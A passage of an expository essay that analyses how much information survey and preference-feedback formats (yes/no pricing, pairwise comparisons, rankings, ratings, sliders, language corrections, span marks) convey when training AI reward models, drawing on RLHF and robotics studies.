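In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow nevertheless recommended the yes/no format. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had asked the panel whether surveys could provide reliable evidence of environmental losses. The panel favoured referendum-style questions, in which respondents vote for or against a programme that would cost their household a stated amount.

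One reason to ask people to vote on a fixed price, rather than name the most they would pay, is that they are used to voting and to accepting or refusing fixed prices. Another is that a fixed price gives them less reason to misreport. Someone who wants a wetland protected and doesn't expect to pay can name an enormous sum when a survey asks for her maximum. If she expects to pay whatever she says, she can name a small sum and hope that others will cover the rest. In a single vote at a fixed price, she does best to vote "yes" exactly when the programme is worth that price to her. This assumes she believes that the vote could affect the decision and that she would really have to pay.

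A survey can make up for how little each answer reveals by asking many people and varying the price from person to person. The share who accept each price then shows how people's limits are distributed, although it reveals little about any one person's limit.

Asking about a second price provides more information per person. The survey asks about a higher price after a "yes" and a lower one after a "no". If people's limits are evenly spread between $0 and $400, asking about $200 and then $300 or $100 places each person in one of four equal ranges. The two answers provide two bits, twice as much as one answer. *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, 1991) showed that a second question makes estimates of willingness to pay more precise.

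But people may answer the second question differently from the first. Someone who has just accepted $200 may suspect that the new price is an attempt to get more money out of her, or that the true cost is open to negotiation. If her limit is $350 but she refuses $300 for either reason, the survey records a limit between $200 and $300.

Such refusals can show up in the totals. If people's limits are spread evenly between $0 and $400, 25% should accept $300 when they see that price first. When $300 comes second, half of the respondents reach it by accepting $200, and half of those have limits above $300, so 25% of all respondents should still accept. But if one in five of the people with limits above $300 refuses out of suspicion, only 20% of all respondents accept. The second answer adds information assuming people treat both prices alike, and this gap shows that they do not.

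Bateman and his colleagues observed this kind of inconsistency between estimates from one price and estimates from two. It disappeared as people gained experience, as did the influence of the prices. A survey that asks each person about only one programme doesn't let them gain that experience, which is a reason to keep its single yes/no question.

The same incentive problem can arise whenever questions adapt to earlier answers and those answers have consequences. If the person looking for a flat realises that each "yes" leads the agent to try a higher rent, and that the agent will use her limit to set the price, she has a reason to refuse rents below her limit. The halving method locates her limit to within 50p in ten answers, but only if she has no reason to hide it.

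### Comparisons for training AI

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were among the first to train complex AI behaviour from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices, and a second system learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

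In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors made comparisons to train systems on simulated robot tasks and Atari video games. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so the 700 comparisons for each of the eight robot tasks took between 35 and 58 minutes. Across all the experiments with human feedback, each task took between about half an hour and five hours of human time. Five hours is enough for 3,600 to 6,000 comparisons at this speed.

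This speed also limits how much information a person can provide in an hour:

3,600 seconds / 5 seconds = 720 answers

3,600 seconds / 3 seconds = 1,200 answers

If each answer picks one of two clips, a person can provide at most 720 to 1,200 bits an hour. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which raises the limit. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, so 5% of answers would be wrong even when one clip was clearly better. Errors at that rate would lower the maximum for two-way choices to about 510 to 860 bits an hour, reached when either answer was equally likely beforehand.

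The 700 answers for a robot task could therefore contain only about 700 bits, as much as about 90 characters of plain text. They were useful because the original rewards for these tasks were fairly simple formulas based on distances, positions and speeds, and because the system only needed to know enough about those rewards to behave well. Premises 2 and 3 of the original argument were therefore both weaker than the size of the neural networks might suggest.

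Christiano and colleagues also tried to learn more from each answer by selecting which pairs to show people. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, then asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The models may disagree most about unusual behaviour that has little bearing on how to do the task well. The researchers call the rule a crude approximation and say that they would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information.

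The researchers found that people compared short clips almost as quickly as still images, and that the answers about clips were significantly more helpful for training. Changing what people see can therefore make their answers more useful without taking much more of their time.

Language models need many more comparisons because people use them for many kinds of requests. The larger datasets in earlier sections range from 25,000 judgements to Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes. Xu and colleagues' set of chatbot replies has 161,000 pairs.

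Reading two chatbot replies usually takes longer than watching two short clips. At one minute per pair, 161,000 comparisons would take one person about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Developers avoid this limit by dividing the work among many people. Chatbot Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each, too few for most of them to get tired. This works for developers who want an average preference, but not for someone who wants a system to learn her own preferences.

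Even a large dataset of comparisons contains a modest amount of information about what people want. Each answer gives at most one bit, so 161,000 comparisons hold at most 20 kilobytes. At the rates of agreement that Casper and colleagues reported, they would hold between about 4 and 9 kilobytes, even if every question were balanced and no answer repeated information from another.

AI judges can reduce the human work. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o made the initial choices and people labelled only 6% of the pairs of chatbot replies, or roughly 9,700. At one minute per pair, that would take about 160 hours instead of 2,700. But the experiment used altered human answers, so the real saving may be smaller. The method also sends people the pairs for which a model's prediction is uncertain. If people find those pairs hard too, their answers will take longer and contain more errors than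 usual.

Researchers have measured the burden on people less thoroughly in robotics. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people helped train robots through comparisons, ratings, corrections and other feedback. Half the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and only five measured mental workload.

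Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual reality experiment in which participants judged how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback when the system asked for it, while others gave it whenever they chose. Volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe participants felt. A robot that collects feedback only when it asks may therefore miss the most useful feedback.

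## Rankings, ratings, reasons and other richer answers

A person who tires after thirty plain comparisons has supplied at most thirty bits, because each comparison allows only two answers. A questioner can raise that limit by allowing more possible answers to each question. The person may then convey more information per minute, but only if the richer answers don't take too much longer or contain too many more errors.

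### The most each format can carry

An answer chosen from k possibilities carries at most log₂ k bits on average. Suppose the agent asks the person which of flats D, G, H and J she likes best. She has four possible answers, so the limit is two bits. If she picks D, the agent learns that she prefers it to G, H and J, which settles three of the six pairs.

The agent can also ask for her least favourite of the four, a format that market researchers call best–worst scaling. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible answers and raises the limit to 3.6 bits. If D is her best and J her worst, the agent knows her preference for five of the six pairs, all except G and H. A full ranking settles that pair too. Four flats can be ranked in 24 ways, so the limit is 4.6 bits.

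| Format | Possible answers | Limit in bits | Options to read | Bits per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Rating out of seven | 7 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Slider with 21 positions, for a pair | 21 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.2 |

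Picking the best of four flats gives twice as much information as picking the better of two, but the person has to read four descriptions instead of two. Asking for both the best and the worst of the four gets more information from the same reading.

An agent could rank all ten flats with five such questions, asking for the best and worst of ten, then of the remaining eight, six, four and two. The limits for the five answers add up to 21.8 bits, exactly what a ranking requires. Sorting by plain comparisons takes 22 answers. The saving in reading is smaller, because she reads about a flat 30 times in the five questions and 44 times in the 22 comparisons.

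Errors reduce the information in every format. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The person picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, and at each step the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. Suppose the four flats have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. She then names her true favourite 64% of the time. A comparison of two flats picked at random gives the agent 0.36 bits about her ranking, a best-of-four answer gives 0.63 and a full ranking gives 1.40. On these figures, asking for the favourite is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.8 times as long as a comparison, and asking for a ranking only if it takes less than 3.9 times as long.

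### Ratings

A person giving a rating reads only one flat and can choose from many numbers, but George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* suggests that people can use only a few of those numbers reliably. Miller reviewed experiments in which people had to identify one stimulus at a time from a known set. Listeners rarely confused four tones of different pitch, but they made many mistakes with larger sets. However many tones the experimenters used, an answer carried no more than about 2.5 bits about which tone had sounded, equivalent to naming about six tones without error. The limit was 1.9 bits for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

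If the figure of 2.5 bits held for flats, a score out of 100 would carry far less than its limit of 6.6 bits. Ten ratings would still carry up to 25 bits, slightly more than a ranking requires, and would take ten answers instead of 22. But some of that information would be about how good the flats are rather than their order. Someone who uses six grades equally often gives two random flats the same grade one time in six, so on average seven or eight of the 45 pairs would be tied.

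Miller's estimate is only a loose guide to preferences. The experimenters knew which tone they had played, but nobody knows the right score for flat A. The listeners also knew the whole set of tones, whereas a person who gives flat A full marks before seeing flat D may have no higher score left if she prefers D. Miller's figures of 2 to 3 bits are for stimuli that differ in one respect, and flats differ in several. When tones varied in both pitch and loudness, listeners conveyed about 3.1 bits, which was more than for pitch alone but less than the sum of the separate limits for pitch and loudness.

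### Sliders

With a slider, a person sees two options and marks how much better one is. This measures strength of preference, which a plain choice does not record. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested this format on robots, and the work also appears in Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

The robot learns how much weight a person gives each feature. A plain choice between two options rules out only the weights on one side of a boundary. An exact slider answer also fixes the size of the difference between the options, which leaves only the weights along a line or flat surface. The robot also has to learn how each person uses the slider, since some people push it to the end for a moderate preference and others do so only for an extreme one.

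In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared sliders with comparisons that had an "about equal" button. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after 20 questions, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions:

| How the robot chose questions | Comparisons | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| By maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
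| By information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Sliders with random questions did almost as well as comparisons with carefully chosen questions, so richer answers helped about as much here as better questions did.

The simulated users, however, answered more consistently than real people. The slider ran from −1 to 1, and the random error in a simulated answer had a standard deviation of 0.1. After pilot trials with people, the researchers set it to 0.35. If the positions a person would choose without error are spread evenly along the slider, each answer then carries about 0.9 bits, well below the limit of 4.4 for 21 positions. A two-way choice with the same random error would give about 0.55 bits, so the slider's advantage is much smaller than the limits suggest. Wilde and colleagues add that the high standard deviation may mean that their model describes people's slider answers poorly.

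They also ran two studies in which people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink, with 18 participants in the first and 14 in the second. Each person answered ten questions per method. The slider answers predicted the person's answers to ten further questions better than the comparisons did (p < 0.001), although in the main analysis those further questions also used the slider. Participants' ratings of the behaviour the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the formats. These participants found comparisons slightly easier than a scale, and they did not find the slider more expressive.

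The extra information may have had little room to improve the results. The robot chose from 120 recorded paths, and many slightly different sets of weights could lead it to the same path. In the driving simulation, the behaviour learned from comparisons chosen by information gain already earned 97% of the best possible reward.

### Corrections in words

A person who sees flat B could also say "somewhere quieter". She would then reveal that she prefers a quieter version of it, and probably that the noise bothers her more than the size or rent, since she could have mentioned those instead.

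*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both inferences. A robot shows a person one movement, and the person replies with a request such as "move faster" or "move farther from the stove". The method represents movements and sentences as lists of numbers, arranged so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a movement describes a faster version. It then trains a reward model to score the changed version above both the original and the versions that other requests would have produced.

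Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each answered 20 questions with corrections and 20 with comparisons, and half of them started with corrections. Although they had to type the corrections, they took 11.3% less time per question than with comparisons, because they watched one movement instead of two and did not have to deliberate over close pairs. In a survey afterwards, they scored the correction method 23.9% higher on average. They also rated the behaviour learned from corrections higher over the session (p < 0.05).

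| Participants who found the format | Corrections | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The number of bits in a correction depends on how many requests the robot can tell apart, not on the number of words. In the kitchen task, the researchers built the robot's training sentences from three features: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. If the robot can distinguish requests for more or less of each, a correction carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In practice the limit is lower because people don't ask the robot to be less successful with the spoon. A request to move more quietly may not get a helpful response, since noise isn't one of the three features.

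Before asking the 20 questions, Hirota and colleagues also had to collect 321 movements and 496 sentences to teach the robot how words relate to motion. This preparation is worthwhile if many people then use the same robot for similar tasks. For a single user, it could take more time than is saved on answers.

### Marking what is good and bad

People comparing long texts spend most of their time reading, so asking them for more than a choice may add little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured the extra time in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators read pairs of long replies from a language model, marked the passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons from a checklist and chose the better reply. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone.

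The plain choices took a long time for the information they carried. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each reply was equally likely to win, this means two annotators agreed about 74% of the time. The earlier formula then gives an error rate of 16% and 0.37 bits per choice, or one bit for every 19 minutes of work.

The researchers used the marks to produce more training data. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each new version formed a pair with the one before it. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per reply, so two replies gave, on average, 9.4 rewritten pairs plus the original choice, or 10.4 pairs instead of one.

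These are not 10.4 bits. Suppose the person says that flat B is too loud and too small. An agent could imagine a quieter B, then a quieter and larger B, and record two comparisons in which each new version beats the last. She answered neither comparison, and both results follow from her remark, so they add no information about her.

The marks themselves could carry more or less than 10.4 bits. If an annotator dislikes five of the 20 sentences in a reply, there are 15,504 possible selections of five, so her marks can carry at most 13.9 bits, not counting her reasons. Much of that may be chance, because agreement between annotators on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator who leaves a passage unmarked may still agree with someone else's criticism of it. This is plausible, but it also means that an unmarked passage reveals little about her opinion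 of it.

The rewritten pairs can also be wrong. No person checked whether each rewrite was an improvement. The researchers suggest a half-edited reply might be worse than the original because its parts no longer fit together, and they caution against simply counting pairs.

Their results support that caution. They scored the trained models with Elo ratings, a chess system in which more wins produce a higher score. In 263 comparisons by four human judges, the model trained on plain choices scored 1465. The model trained on all 1,303 rewritten pairs scored 1634, and another trained on a sample of 277 scored 1620. Removing almost four fifths of the pairs made no detectable difference, so the advantage over plain choices seems to have come from what the pairs contained. Some of that content came from the language model that rewrote the pairs, not from the annotators.

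### One comparison per aspect

Annotators can also make several comparisons after examining a pair once. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watch two attempts at a task, name the aspects that matter, such as speed or care, and say which attempt was better on each. For a task in which a robot puts toast on a plate, annotators gave over 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 different names for the aspects. Each answer took about 50% less time than a single overall choice.

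The answers overlap, since an attempt that is better for "speed" is probably also better for "efficiency", so five answers about a pair usually carry less than five bits. They also may not reveal the person's priorities. If the agent asks which of two flats is quieter, her answer describes the flats but doesn't show how much rent she would pay for quiet. In this method, the trained robot takes a separate target for each aspect, and the user can change those targets later.

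Keeping the aspects apart can still help a great deal. In one simulated task, the robot had seen fast attempts at putting a nut on the left peg and slow attempts on the right peg. The goal was to use the right peg quickly, which no example showed. Torne and colleagues' method scored 1.19 on a measure of speed and success, while a system trained on the same number of overall comparisons scored 0.73. The gain therefore came from knowing which aspect each answer was about. In a second task, moving two objects, the success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

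In four tasks with a real robot arm, the method's success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than the next best alternative's. Each method had 20 trials per task.

### Judging groups

A person may be able to judge many options at a glance if a screen arranges them well. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that sorts a simulated robot's movements into clusters of similar ones. The user selects two groups, removes any movement that doesn't belong, and says which group is better. The system then creates as many pairs as there are movements in the larger group.

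Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used this interface and a plain comparison interface for 21 minutes each. They were teaching a one-legged robot to hop to the right, so the researchers could check their answers against a known goal. The group interface produced 86.7% more pairs in the same time, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the plain interface. The robot's final behaviour was better with the group interface in seven of the ten cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

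As with the rewritten texts, the number of pairs overstates the information. Judging one group of eight better than another produces eight pairs, but the judgment is a single two-way answer and carries at most one bit. The researchers first tried forming all 64 possible pairs from such groups, as an earlier system had done, but the robot then often settled on mediocre behaviour.

In tests with simulated users, a derived pair could be worth less than a plain comparison. When every method had the same number of pairs, groups selected by an algorithm led to worse behaviour than plain comparisons did (p = 0.035). Groups that the simulated users selected themselves, to cover the whole range from bad to good, did slightly better than plain comparisons, though not significantly. Those users chose their groups using the true rewards, but a real user who knows what she wants may be able to do something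 similar. Her choice of groups would then give the system information beyond her verdict.

### Information that comes with the choice

A questioner can sometimes learn more from a plain comparison by timing the answer. Xing's perception experiment found that the time people took to choose carried information about the size of a difference. Suppose the person picks flat I over F in two seconds and I over H in nine. If her quicker choice reflects a stronger preference, F is further below I than H is, so she probably prefers H to F, even though the agent never asked her to compare them.

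*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to training reward models. It ranks a set of comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, then uses the Plackett–Luce model to fit utilities to both the choices and the order of the gaps. Only the order counts, so the method works without specifying how many seconds correspond to a given difference in utility. It ranks each person's answers separately so that slow reading is not mistaken for a weak preference. A comparison with nothing to rank it against has the same effect as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

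In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues found no benefit from real response times in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models. The workers also had to explain their choices and judge several qualities separately, which probably obscured any link between response time and strength of preference. Asking people whether one reply was "slightly" or "clearly" better improved the reward model's score on a separate test by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points.

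Agreement between annotators worked better. Four people had judged each pair, and the method treated a unanimous choice as a stronger preference than a divided one. This raised the test score by 3.0 points, or matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. The method needs several people to judge each pair, so it reduces the number of pairs but not the number of human answers. It also cannot help an agent with a single client, and for a group it cannot distinguish a weak shared preference from strong opposing ones.

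### The case for plain comparisons

Casper and colleagues argue that developers face a trade-off between rich and efficient feedback, and they list it among the fundamental problems of learning from human feedback. The extra 36 seconds for marking passages doesn't necessarily refute this, because richer formats can shift work away from the person answering. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked reasons on a checklist, which the researchers could write only after three other annotators had marked 100 replies. Hirota and colleagues' robot needed sentences and movements prepared for it. A plain comparison needs no such preparation, and developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers whatever the options are.

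Ratings can also conflict with direct comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores out of seven and direct comparisons for the same language model replies. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the comparisons about 60% of the time. Random answers would disagree only 50% of the time if every pair had a winner, so ties probably explain much of the figure. But people also seemed to judge by different standards in the two tasks. They gave higher scores to more detailed replies, and put more weight on accuracy when they compared two replies.

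This disagreement supports using comparisons only if they are closer to what people would want on reflection, which the study does not establish. Models trained on comparisons did better when judges compared replies but not when judges scored them, so the format affected the evaluation as well as the training. Shah and colleagues' city-distance task is better evidence because it had correct answers, but comparing had much less of an advantage on questions of taste.

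Theory also gives a reason to think that comparisons lose less than their one-bit limit suggests. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin prove that, for many kinds of problem, a system can learn from comparisons almost as efficiently as from numerical rewards. The system picks one outcome as a reference and has people compare other outcomes with it. It estimates each outcome's numerical reward from the share of people who prefer that outcome to the reference, as in the earlier formula for differences in utility. It then passes these estimates to an existing learning algorithm that tolerates small errors. It asks people only about outcomes whose rewards it cannot yet estimate from earlier answers, so it can practise a task many more times without asking many more questions.

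The proof assumes that choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, and that the rewards are neither too far apart nor too complicated to estimate from a limited number of answers. The paper also covers preferences that no set of utilities can represent, but the system then looks for behaviour that no alternative beats more than half the time. "Little more cost" describes how the requirements grow as the task gets harder, so the constants can still be large. In the earlier table, estimating one difference in utility from repeated choices took at least 127 answers, while an error-free numerical reward would give it immediately. The theorem is therefore more reassuring for a developer with thousands of annotators than for an agent with one client.

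Comparisons can also work better than labels on single items, even when both have only two possible answers. In Torne and colleagues' simulated task with two objects, systems trained on overall comparisons succeeded 73% to 79% of the time, while two systems trained on whether each attempt had succeeded did so 9% and 17% of the time.

Entropy helps explain this gap. If 4% of attempts succeed, a success-or-failure label carries only 0.24 bits on average. A comparison between two failures can carry close to a full bit if one attempt got visibly further than the other. This advantage depends on successes being rare. On the task with the two pegs, systems trained on overall comparisons did no better than those trained on success labels. If half of all attempts succeed, each label carries a full bit, and the person needs to watch only one attempt to give it.
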